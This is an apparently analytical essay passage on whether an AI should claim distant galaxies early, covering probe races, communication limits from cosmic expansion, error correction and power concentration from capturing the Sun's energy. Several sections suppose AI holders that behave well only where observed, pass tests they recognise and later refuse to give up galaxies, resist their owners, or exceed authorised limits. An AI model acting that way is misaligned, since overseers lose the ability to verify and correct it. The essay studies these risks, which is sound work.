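Another strategy is to collect resources nearby before heading for distant targets. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. The weaker group can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first takes over nearby stars, it can use their resources to launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. With fewer than seven years of gathering, its probes would be too slow to win, and with more than 40, they would leave too late. The stronger group loses only because it didn't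 also claim nearby stars before launching, which it could have done.

For the AI, this makes the solar system's resources more important than the date of the first interstellar launch. A group that controlled most of the Sun's output could launch later and still overtake its rivals. But an AI that tried to get ahead this way would create the lead within the solar system that MacAskill fears.

### When a later ship arrives first

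A ship that leaves d years late at speed v₂ overtakes an earlier one at speed v₁ after a distance of

D = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where speeds are fractions of the speed of light and distances are in light years. For a ship that leaves 100 years late, the results are:

| Earlier ship | Later ship | Distance at which the later ship passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 60% | 300 light years |
| 80% | 90% | 720 light years |
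| 98% | 99% | 9,700 light years |
| 99% | 99% | never |

Even 9,700 light years is less than a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. For other galaxies, a small gain in speed matters more than a century's head start. A ship travelling to Andromeda at near the speed of light could leave 100 years late and still arrive first if it were only about 0.004% faster. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year for a speed improvement of one part in a billion.

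If both sides' probes travel at the same top speed, the one that leaves later never catches up. Dust and radiation damage faster probes more severely, so there may be a practical speed limit that neither side can exceed, however much energy it has. When the target is nearby, a short head start is enough to beat even a faster ship. A ship travelling at half the speed of light takes 8.4 years to reach the nearest star, so one travelling at 60% of the speed of light has to leave within 1.4 years of it to arrive first.

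Because space is expanding, a group could also escape for good by heading for a galaxy at the edge of its range, which anyone who left later would be unable to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine that the dominant group might not discover where the fugitives had gone until it was too late to catch them. But at Ord's rate, a lead of 100 years would put only about 300 galaxies beyond pursuit, and only for ships travelling at almost the speed of light. Such an escape would be a serious problem if even one lost galaxy could become the source of a disaster, but it would hardly affect how much humanity keeps.

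Improving technology gives groups a reason to wait before launching. Sandberg thinks that rational groups might all wait until their ships could hardly improve, but that the richest would then win everywhere. A poorer group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. If its probes are slower than the best available, the richer group can still respond by sending faster ones. Suppose a rival sends probes to Andromeda at 80% of light speed, and the AI can launch at 99%. The AI could start 600,000 years later and still get there first, but to reach the nearest star first, it would have to launch within about a year of the rival.

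An AI with a mandate to keep humanity's long-term options open could keep its launchers ready and send probes only if someone else did. Until a rival launched, people could still choose to leave the universe untouched. For this to work, the AI would have to detect the rival's launch, know where the probes were going, and have faster ones of its own. It would need to launch first only if a rival was about to reach the same top speed. The policy would still alarm other governments, because the launchers could double as weapons. An enforceable agreement not to launch would therefore be safer.

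### Burning what the race is for

A race to secure resources can also use them up. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson imagined colonists who move outwards in short hops. At each stop they can save local resources for later or use them to build the next wave of ships. Those who use more get ahead and leave more descendants at the frontier. After many generations, the frontier belongs to colonists who use almost everything to keep moving, even if the first settlers wanted the resources for something else.

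Armstrong and Sandberg reply that long-range probes leave little time for this kind of evolution, because habits have little chance to change if only two or three generations separate the first launch from the last star. Sandberg also finds that high speed needn't use up much of the universe. The volume a civilization must harvest grows in proportion to the energy of its probes, so the radius grows only with the cube root of that energy. Even a probe with 100 million times the kinetic energy would require a harvesting region about 464 times as wide.

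But he describes one situation in which competitors could use up almost any amount of resources. If both sides have reached the top speed, each can improve its chances only by launching more probes, like someone buying more lottery tickets. A group might even send probes that will probably fail, hoping that the other side's fail too.

In a simple economic model of such contests, two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. When neither can do better by changing its spending, each spends V/4, so together they use up half the prize's value. With n equal rivals, the fraction is (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten rivals. A real race for galaxies would have more complicated rules, but the rivals would still be tempted to outspend one another.

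The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the problem in its most general form in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He uses the word "locusts" for agents that care only about consuming resources and spreading as fast as they can. People who want to do something worthwhile with the stars have to spend some resources on it or leave some unused, while locusts do neither. If the fastest way to expand is to burn everything, anyone who wants to keep up has to do the same.

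This is a problem for Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is about the share of resources each side gets. Alice might copy the locusts perfectly and still get only half of what is left of the galaxies after the race. How much she loses depends on the technology. If the best expansion strategy takes only a little energy and leaves the stars shining, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, Alice can copy it and have nearly everything left for her own goals. If rivals use up resources on long-odds attempts to expand at close to the speed of light, she may win very little.

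To allow for this, let b be the fraction of the resources that the AI would burn in a race. Claiming early then wins if

h(1 − b) > 1 − L

If b is 0.5, an early claim can be worthwhile only if a rival threatens more than half of everything, even when the holder is certain to obey. With the same b and an L of 0.9, the holder needs only a 20% chance of obeying. The AI's own launch may start the race, because groups that would have waited could see its probes leaving and use whatever they have to get there first. In that case, the AI should count b among the losses from claiming early, and should also expect its launch to make rival launches more likely.

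## Whether distant holdings would still obey people on Earth

An AI that claimed galaxies first would preserve humanity's options only if its machines later did what people asked. The test h > 1 − L uses a single number, h, for the machines' answerability, but answerability must vary with distance. A machine at the nearest star could ask people on Earth a question and receive the answer in under nine years. From most of the galaxies that fast probes could reach, a machine could never get a message to Earth.

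### How many messages can pass

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light leaving today could ever cover, 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Every journey or signal uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. A probe that travels a distance R at an average speed v (as a fraction of light speed) uses R/v, and each signal between the new colony and home uses another R. The colony sends the first signal, and the two sides then take turns. They can exchange exactly n signals if

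R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years

The share of the final territory in which at least n signals can pass between a colony and home is 1/(1 + vn)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. With one signal, the colony can report home but will never hear back. With two, it also receives a reply, and with three, it can answer that reply. At about 26% of light speed, half the territory can never signal home. Close to light speed, that share rises to seven-eighths, and Olson compares settling this territory to settling the inside of a black hole.

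With Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies, the formula gives these results:

| Average speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies claimed | Can report home | Can also receive a reply | Can answer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | 15 million (75%) | 12 million (58%) | 9 million (46%) |
| 26% | 350 million | 180 million (50%) | 100 million (28%) | 62 million (18%) |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 740 million (30%) | 310 million (13%) | 160 million (6%) |
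| 80% | 10 billion | 1.8 billion (17%) | 580 million (6%) | 260 million (3%) |
| 99% | 19 billion | 2.5 billion (13%) | 730 million (4%) | 310 million (2%) |

The totals are higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's because Olson assumes that each settled galaxy launches new ships, so the settlement front doesn't slow down as space expands.

Conversations with nearby galaxies can last much longer. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 signals with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, although a question and its answer would take at least 12 million years. The number of signals falls to about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, and is unlimited within the Local Group.

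### Orders can go out where reports can't come back

Olson's limit applies to messages from the colony to Earth. People on Earth can still send orders to every galaxy their probes can reach, as long as the signal leaves in time. They would have about a billion years to send a decision to a galaxy 15.5 billion light years away, and about ten billion years for one 9 billion light years away. They could deliberate for a very long time and still be able to tell nearly all the probes what to do.

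However, nobody on Earth could ever find out whether the probes in the outer region had done it. *Basic geometric and kinematic features of the Standard Cosmological Model* (2017) derives the same limit that Ord gives for getting a reply to a signal sent from Earth, which is half the radius of the reachable universe.

People on Earth need more than one report to check whether a colony obeys them. If they time an order to arrive with the probe, the colony can acknowledge it in its first signal. If that signal reveals a mistake, people on Earth must send a second signal to correct it and receive a third to learn whether the correction worked. If probes travel at 99% of light speed, fewer than 2% of the claimed galaxies are close enough for all three signals to arrive.

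Billions of satisfactory reports from nearby galaxies would be weak evidence that AIs were obeying in galaxies too far away for their signals ever to reach Earth, even if all the probes ran the same program. People could use the reports to judge how common random faults were in the distant galaxies. But an AI that intended to disobey could calculate whether anyone on Earth would ever see what it did, and behave well wherever they would.

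### The galaxies that a delay would lose

Raising the average speed of expansion from 50% to 99% of light speed increases the number of claimed galaxies almost eightfold, but only about doubles the number from which a reply to a correction could reach Earth. An AI that measured its success by the number of galaxies it held would send its probes as fast as it could. If it counted only the galaxies that people could supervise, the extra speed would be worth much less.

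The same geometry weakens the case for leaving early. The galaxies lost to cosmic expansion during a delay lie at the very edge of the probes' range, so their holders could never have reported home. People could supervise holdings in the Local Group indefinitely, but its galaxies will never recede out of reach, so expansion sets no deadline for claiming them. Leaving early also keeps a few more galaxies close enough for their holders to report home, but only in the same tiny proportion. A rival on Earth would change the calculation, since it could take nearby galaxies as well as distant ones.

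Whether a galaxy that can't send a signal back is worth holding depends on what people want from it. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gather distant resources, to calculate better ways of using that planet and to fortify it. Olson points out that such a mind would gain nothing from resources too far away to send a signal back, so it should stop expanding at that distance. He compares settlements farther out to great-great-grandchildren, whom people may care about without expecting to meet them. People who care about the settlements in that way gain something if the holder carries out their wishes, but they can't observe what it does, so they have to trust it completely.

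People could also gather some evidence by testing a holder nearby first. A probe sent at 99% of light speed to a star 1,000 light years away could report back within about 2,000 years, and at Ord's rate the delay would put one part in 2.5 million of the reachable universe out of reach. A test at NGC 300 would take about 12 million years and lose around 0.2%. The shorter test is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of disobedience only slightly, though people couldn't tell from 2,000 years of good behaviour what a machine will do after a billion.

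### Sending the decision after the probes

One way to claim early and decide later is to launch the probes, deliberate at home and beam the conclusion to them. Christiano thought ships would probably travel slowly enough for this to work. He doubted that people would need to do this, but thought it would be fairly painless if everything else failed.

A signal from Earth could easily overtake a probe. If people deliberated for 10,000 years before sending it, it would pass a probe travelling at 99% of light speed after about a million light years, less than halfway to Andromeda. But a probe that coasts inert, as Armstrong and Sandberg's do, might not detect the signal. Someone would then have to repeat the message until the probe had arrived and built a receiver. If the probe were travelling at 99% of light speed to a galaxy 5 billion light years away, a signal timed to arrive with it would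 have to leave Earth about 50 million years after the launch. At 80% of light speed the delay would be about 1.3 billion years, and at 50% about 6 billion.

Slower expansion leaves a larger share of the territory able to exchange messages with Earth, but it also requires a transmitter that lasts much longer. Colonies along the way could store the decision and pass it on, so the transmitter on Earth wouldn't need to last as long, but every colony in the chain would have to relay the decision honestly.

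To keep obeying people on Earth, a probe has to preserve its receiver, its way of recognizing genuine orders and its rule about who may give them. The people on Earth need to keep control of the transmitter and of whatever codes prove that an order is theirs. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols so that a receiver can repair a damaged message, could deal with noise on the way, but they can't reveal that the wrong person sent the message.

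Christiano's main worry about the scheme was that a hostile party that took over the people at home could use the same channel to take over their descendants abroad. It would gain more if the probes obeyed more reliably. If the chance of someone capturing the transmitter is one in a million each year, the risk is about 1% over 10,000 years of deliberation, but capture is almost certain over 50 million years of repeating the message.

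Designers could program the probes to accept only one order, or to ignore anything sent after a certain date. Either rule would shorten the period of danger, but it would stop people from correcting a decision they came to regret. Requiring approval from several separate transmitters would make theft harder, but any one of them could then block a decision if it failed or its operators refused.

A distant probe that received two contradictory orders would have little chance of finding out which was genuine. If it had travelled at 99% of light speed to a galaxy 5 billion light years away, it could send a question to Earth and get an answer, but the expansion of space would stretch the exchange to roughly 35 billion years. If it had travelled there at half the speed of light, the answer would never arrive.

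### Probes that wait for a signal

The probes could instead build their receivers after they arrive. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes small spacecraft that would carry an advanced AI and microscopic robots to each destination. There, the AI and robots would build up industry, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A large array could pick up signals far too faint for a probe weighing a few kilograms to detect.

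Ord notes that the spacecraft would first have to survive for millions of years between galaxies and still be able to slow down and found an outpost. He suggests using damage-resistant parts, making the spacecraft able to repair itself, and either carrying spares or sending several spacecraft. High speed would help a little, because time passes more slowly aboard a fast ship. At 99% of light speed, its parts would age about a seventh as much as they would at rest, though dust would do more damage.

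The designers have to choose how active the holder will be after it arrives. A machine that shuts down and listens for one message has few opportunities to change, but it can't keep a rival out, so it has not really claimed the galaxy. Guarding the galaxy requires a machine to observe its surroundings, repair itself and respond to opponents its designers never met, so it will probably have to learn, which will change it.

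The holder also needs a rule for what to do if no message comes. People might still be deliberating, they might have died out, or their transmitter might have broken. After a certain date, the expansion of space will prevent any further message from arriving. If the rule is to keep waiting, the galaxy stays closed to everyone forever. If the rule lets the holder start using the galaxy after a billion years, the designers have chosen what happens to the galaxy unless someone overrules them in time. An AI with the mandate would have to write a rule like this before the launch, when people had not yet decided anything.

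### What error correction can preserve

Digital records can stay intact for billions of years if something keeps repairing them. Suppose a probe stores 10^16 bits, a little over a petabyte, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. The probe keeps 15 copies, compares them every year and restores each bit to its value in most copies. An error becomes permanent only if at least eight copies of the same bit flip in the same year. Across 20 billion probes and ten billion years, the chance of even one permanent error is about one in 80 million.

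That figure assumes that the copies fail independently and that the probe compares them every year, which it can't do while switched off. At the same error rate, ten million years of unattended flight would scramble all 15 copies beyond recovery, so the probe would need to switch on regularly for maintenance or use a storage material that hardly ages.

Preserving the behaviour of a mind that learns is a different problem, because its working memory is supposed to change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill summarizes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for an AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would store the original AI in several places and periodically reload it to check whether the working versions still held the original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

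Critics doubt that a machine that stores data reliably will also behave reliably. In an exchange in *The control problem*, one participant claimed that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to stay essentially uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. The other replied that this attributed a "magical quality" to error-correcting codes, which don't work across the different levels at which a system operates. The second participant is right that protecting a machine's bits doesn't protect everything the machine does with them. A reloaded copy of the original would still catch some changes that comparing bits would miss. But it would have any flaws its designers left in the original, and the working version might have learned enough to mislead it.

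A probe could also disobey because it never changes. Ord warns that over billions of years a civilization's values might drift so far that its original aims fail, and that it might be more accurate to say a new civilization had replaced it. He leaves open whether the change would be for the better. If the people at home change while the probe does not, it may receive a decision from beings who look nothing like the humans in its memory. The probe could reject its rightful owners if it defines humanity too strictly, or accept an impostor if its definition is too loose.

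Drift makes it harder to limit expansion than to continue it. Olson argues that a policy of stopping at a particular distance needs values that stay consistent across vast distances and times. Endless expansion needs only that the settlers of each galaxy have some reason to settle the next, and the reason can be different every time. If each hop covered 50 million light years, expanding across 10 billion light years would take 200 generations of settlement. If there were an order to stop, only the settlers who forgot it would found new colonies.

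Some of these dangers also affect probes launched after people have decided, which have to cross the same distances without breaking down or losing their orders. The only risk that counts against claiming early is the additional risk that a probe will miss or reject the later order, or misidentify its sender. If people deliberate for 10,000 years, the loss from waiting is about one part in 500,000 at Ord's rate. Claiming early is worthwhile only if the additional risk is smaller than that, and nobody has built anything that would justify such confidence.

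### Taking the deliberators along

People could avoid the long wait for instructions by sending copies of themselves, or of delegates they trust, to decide on the spot. Storage might not be a major obstacle. Olson cites estimates that a human brain contains hundreds of terabytes of information, give or take a factor of ten, and that current techniques can store hundreds of petabytes in a gram of DNA. That is roughly a thousand minds per gram, so a record of everyone alive today would weigh about eight tonnes. A 30-gram probe could not carry that much, but it could carry several thousand representatives if it could spare the mass. It is unknown whether anyone could record a mind in that form or run it again afterwards.

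These passengers, who travel as recorded minds, don't need a link to Earth, and anyone who seized the transmitter couldn't command them. Their ability to deliberate well has to survive the journey, including the disagreements among them. Error correction could protect the recordings in storage, but once the minds are running, it can't distinguish damage from a change of mind. The designers would not want it to prevent changes of mind, since deliberation requires them.

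The copies would also make many decisions instead of one. If the copies in each of 1,000 galaxies independently have a 99% chance of reaching the same conclusion as people on Earth, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. People who want variety could accept this, but it would thwart anyone who wanted the whole universe left empty, since dissenting copies in a single galaxy could send out probes of their own.

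In principle, designers could make the copies agree by running them as identical programs with identical information. People at home could run the same program and know the outcome in galaxies they would never hear from. But then the copies could not use anything they discovered on arrival, and people could just as well run the program before launch and send its conclusion.

If the copies are free to learn, they will become separate societies, and history gives little reason to expect distant societies to accept decisions from home. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message to NGC 300 would take 24 million times as long. Copies of the same people might remain loyal longer than colonists did, but nobody has tested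 this over even a century.

### Safe from rivals, and from its owners

If a holder refused an order, people might not be able to take the galaxy back. MacAskill thinks star systems may be strongly defence-dominant, meaning much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first allocation of them could last indefinitely. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage on Earth, but attackers eventually invented ways to overcome them. If civilization has already discovered nearly every useful technology, attackers will have no such invention left to make.

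Owners could trade star systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Under finders keepers, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep their advantage. An auction would favour those who were richest at the time. MacAskill warns that an allocation based on moral principles could also go wrong, if the principles were mistaken and nobody could revise the result. Any of these arrangements could be locked in even if the owners were physically able to change it, because they might never choose to.

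Early claiming depends on defence being strong. If attackers had the advantage, a rival could take the galaxy later. But defences that stop a rival would also stop people on Earth from retaking it. Suppose that capturing a galaxy takes 1,000 times the resources its holder spends on defence. A holder that devoted a whole galaxy to defence could resist anyone with fewer than 1,000 similar galaxies, including its owners. People who had stayed in the solar system to deliberate would have one star against perhaps 250 billion, so they couldn't win by force even if defenders had no advantage.

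The holder therefore has to yield only to its owners. A recall code built into every probe could do this, but anyone who stole the code could take control of all the galaxies at once, so the arrangement would again depend on security on Earth. Using a separate code for each galaxy would limit the damage from a theft, but people would then have to guard billions of codes.

A claim could also be designed to expire unless people renewed it. Since signals from home can reach every claimed galaxy for a very long time, people on Earth could keep sending renewals while they deliberated, and a holder that stopped receiving them would dismantle its defences. This would prevent a forgotten claim from lasting forever, but a failed transmitter could leave a galaxy open to rivals. It would not help against a holder that had decided to stay, because a holder that refused an order to leave could also refuse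 to dismantle its defences. People would have to make sure before the launch that the holder would give up its claim, since nothing they sent afterwards could force it to.

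## How much power early expansion would put in one place

A holder would become enormously powerful at home long before its probes reached another galaxy. To launch at scale, it would need machines that could mine Mercury, build solar collectors and run the launchers without human workers. The energy from those collectors could also run factories, computers and weapons.

### What the Sun's energy is worth to whoever captures it

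The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, around two billion times the roughly 1.7 × 10^17 watts that Earth intercepts. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, rounds this ratio to a billion. He fears that the Sun's energy could let a country or company with a brief lead outgrow everyone else.

Energy use has much less room to grow on Earth than in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts humanity's energy use at about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the planet. Energy use could grow 10,000-fold, or double about 13 times, before it matched that sunlight. Growth would probably have to stop sooner, because fusion plants producing even half that much power would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Capturing the Sun's full output would allow another 31 doublings beyond those 13.

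If one country captured 0.1% of the Sun's output, it would have about two million times as much energy as a country that stayed on Earth could collect by covering the whole planet with solar panels. The second country would have had nothing taken from it and might be richer than ever, but it would depend on the goodwill of a neighbour it could never match in industry or in war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares capturing sunlight this way to seizing land. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology, and the modern state remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

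Even the slower launch, which uses only a millionth of the Sun's output, would give the AI a huge lead, with about 2,000 times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. The AI could avoid most of this build-up by launching a single probe and letting its copies carry out the rest of the expansion. But the first machines to settle another galaxy would then control all of its resources, with nobody nearby to check on them.

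### From a million tonnes to a whole planet

In a debate with Jordan Stone about how fast this industry could grow, one commenter started from Mercury's mass, roughly 10^23 kilograms. A colony that began with a million tonnes of machines (10^9 kilograms) would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude to use up the planet, or about 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take just under four years.

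A million tonnes is nearly 70 times the mass of everything people now have in orbit, based on the figure in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). But a colony that started with a thousand tonnes would need only ten more doublings. Observers could also easily underestimate the growth, because after 37 of the 47 doublings the machines would have used only a thousandth of Mercury. They would take the rest in the last ten months.

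Nobody has shown that such machines could double every month. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses US industrial data to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its factories and equipment if robots and AI did all the work. With today's production methods, such an economy would double about every year if it reinvested everything, or about every two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. At those rates, 47 doublings would take about 47 or 94 years. Binder's data also come from industry on Earth, which doesn't have to operate in a vacuum or far from its suppliers.

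*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year at first, but expects microscopic machines to eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. Stone thinks a full set of collectors would take 20 to 60 years to build, but calls this a subjective opinion. The commenter's four-year timeline would require technology far beyond today's, and the calculation ignores the need to get rid of waste heat.

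The doubling time also determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose two holders start with colonies of the same size, use the same technology and leave each other alone. If one starts d years earlier and both double every T years, the leader's share when the material runs out will be

1/(1 + 2^(−d/T))

| Doubling time | Leader's share after a 1-month head start | After a 1-year head start | After a 5-year head start |
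|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1 year | 51% | 67% | 97% |
| 2 years | 51% | 59% | 85% |
| 5 years | 50% | 53% | 67% |

If the machines double every month, whoever starts a year early gets almost everything. An AI could shut everyone else out by starting first, even if it only wanted to be ready to launch.

### Whether Earth or space decides the contest

Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. First, someone could take control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody did, someone could take control of the solar system by surrounding the Sun with collectors. Finally, someone could take control of the galaxy by reaching other stars first. Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, with almost nothing left for the third because whoever controls the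 Sun's energy could keep everyone else from leaving the solar system.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that the first stage might matter even more. He thinks there is so much room for growth on Earth that one country could become dominant without going into space. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argues that growth would keep speeding up once AI and robots could do all the work, because an economy could turn its output into more workers. In his simple model, an economy of initial size Y₀ reaches

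Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

at time t, where k sets the pace. Larger economies grow faster in this model. If two isolated economies start at sizes 2 and 1, the smaller one has only doubled by the time the larger one's output heads towards infinity. Real economies would run into physical limits first, but by then the larger one might produce nearly everything.

Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so the leader must start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States or China might reach that point by leading in AI. He considers copying a more serious obstacle, since countries that are behind can adopt inventions without discovering them. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* answered that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they wouldn't help much against a country advancing at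 100 times the normal rate. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a similar process, in which AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce one another until an early lead becomes permanent.

Davidson thinks a lead on Earth would eventually disappear without new resources. The leader would reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if the leader took the solar system's resources while it had 90% of the world's output, it could keep that 90% indefinitely. He doesn't know whether a leader could take more than its existing share. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw the danger in time.

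Being first in space might give a country more than its existing share. Solar collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out. Forethought also mentions scarce orbital slots, and materials already in space that don't need to be launched from Earth. The first mover might also scatter debris around Earth to stop rivals from leaving. Forethought estimates that about a million tons of debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, would make ordinary launches unworkable unless shielding or avoidance improved. That is about the mass of the starting colony in the 47-doubling example, so a group able to launch the colony could probably launch the debris too. But Forethought thinks that shielding might defeat such a blockade and that nobody could create one quickly or in secret.

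Stone gives a 20% chance that someone could hide the early stages of building the collectors, perhaps by disguising the work as asteroid mining. One commenter objected that the project would need a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Another argued that everyone with the necessary technology would start expanding at once, because a year's delay would be decisive. Stone answered that a country falling behind on Earth might put its resources into space instead and overtake the leader.

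Stone's and Davidson's views are compatible. Growth on Earth could decide who leads, and the Sun's energy could then make that lead permanent. Timing is therefore very important for the mandate, because an AI that captured the Sun's energy for one side would lock in that year's balance of power before people had decided whether to keep it.

### Who could refuse a later decision

If one state has built and owns the collectors, and humanity then decides to leave the galaxies alone, that state's leaders could refuse to comply. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can abandon them, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a ruler with loyal automated forces would no longer need these people.

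Other countries could restrain the leaders early on. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, which would give them bargaining power until the leaders could make their own chips. Clear international law would also help. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, other governments would probably be more willing to stop a resource grab, while they still can, if it plainly violates that law.

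A company would also have to deal with its own government. Davidson considers a firm with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines. Nine doublings would turn that into $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. If they came monthly, the government would have nine months to act, while the company lobbied against interference and tried to make officials depend on its services. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the world this way but probably wouldn't.

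If a single AI held everything on behalf of all humanity, no country could use the fleet against the others. But the AI could refuse to obey, and there would be no second fleet to stop it. Anyone able to rewrite its instructions could also make it ignore everyone else. People would have to rely on the AI's design and on any shutdown method that still worked.

If many holders had separate fleets, each could refuse only the use of its own share, and the others could combine against it. But a decision to leave the universe untouched would need every holder's cooperation, since any one of them could launch a probe. The fleets also might not stay equal. If two fleets started at the same size and one doubled every 11 months and the other every 12, the faster one would be about 12 times as large after 40 years.

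Holders could also form blocs. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If growth keeps speeding up, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being excluded later might keep people from forming the first bloc, though a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold it together.

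Separate fleets still offer the best protection against one party refusing on everyone's behalf. To keep that protection, the holders would have to agree on limits to growth before the fleets became very unequal, and inspect one another to enforce those limits. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder expects such restraint to be difficult because competition makes it unstable.

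### Whether an obedient holder's power is humanity's own

A fleet that always obeyed humanity would still receive its orders from particular people. This is a problem for the argument that an obedient holder has no power of its own and would only make humanity more powerful, as an army that always obeys parliament makes parliament more powerful.

MacAskill points out that whoever builds a superintelligent AI has to choose its chain of command. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, even when the AI's constitution is unclear or someone wants to change it. The board might hand this power to the public, but it would be free not to. The holder's answerability then depends on two probabilities:

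h = (chance that the machines obey the board) × (chance that the board carries out humanity's choice)

If the first is 99.999% and the second is 90%, h is just under 90%. For a 10,000-year delay at Christiano's rate, an early claim requires a total risk below 1 in 100,000. Making the machines more reliable would hardly help, because almost all of the risk comes from the board. Some of that risk would exist without a launch, since the board would already control a superintelligent AI. Only the risk that the launch adds counts against claiming early, but it could add a great deal, because the board would no longer need the countries and suppliers that might have restrained it.

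A mistake in the mandate could also be hard to notice. Suppose the people who wrote it wanted to protect the option of an untouched universe, but the AI measures options by counting possible futures. It could pass every test of obedience, because it would be following its instructions as it understood them, and its reports could be accurate. To find the mistake, people would have to compare the AI's actions with what they wanted, and by then Mercury might be gone. They could require the AI to stop for approval each time its industry grew a thousandfold. In the commenter's example, this would give them four chances to object after the start, ten months apart.

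An AI that refused only illegal orders wouldn't be much of a safeguard, because it might help one company take all of Mercury, which US law doesn't clearly forbid. One research question in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is when an AI should refuse to help with an apparent power grab that doesn't obviously break the law.

If the holder refused an order, people could overrule it only while it still depended on Earth for chips, spare parts or launches. That period could be very short. The world now uses about one part in 20 trillion of the energy the Sun gives off. If the machines' energy supply grows in proportion to their mass, and reaches the Sun's full output when Mercury is used up, the million-tonne colony would pass the world's present energy use by its third doubling. By the first of the four approvals, it would have about 200 times that much. People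 would then be relying mainly on the fleet's willingness to stop, although more energy doesn't automatically make a fleet unbeatable.

An authority that enforced a delay in expansion would also concentrate power, as Hanson warns, but it could enforce the delay by controlling launch equipment, without capturing the Sun's energy.

### Whether AI systems stay within their limits

The AI in the example would have to do only what people had authorized, even when a larger action seemed to serve its mandate better. Suppose a developer today found in internal tests that a new model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do, and cancelled the release.

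That result would apply only to a present-day system, and an AI able to take a planet apart might be much better or much worse at respecting limits. The tests would also have worked, because the developer would have found the problem while it could still withhold the model. If people discovered the same fault in a holder that already ran its own factories in space, they would have no such remedy.

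Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence that an AI is as reliable as early claiming requires. If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, the results show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For a 30-year delay at Christiano's rate, the risk of disobedience has to be under 1 in 33 million. Showing this would take about 100 million tests in a row without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the real situation closely, and an AI that recognized them as tests could behave well in every one and still refuse to give up the galaxies later.
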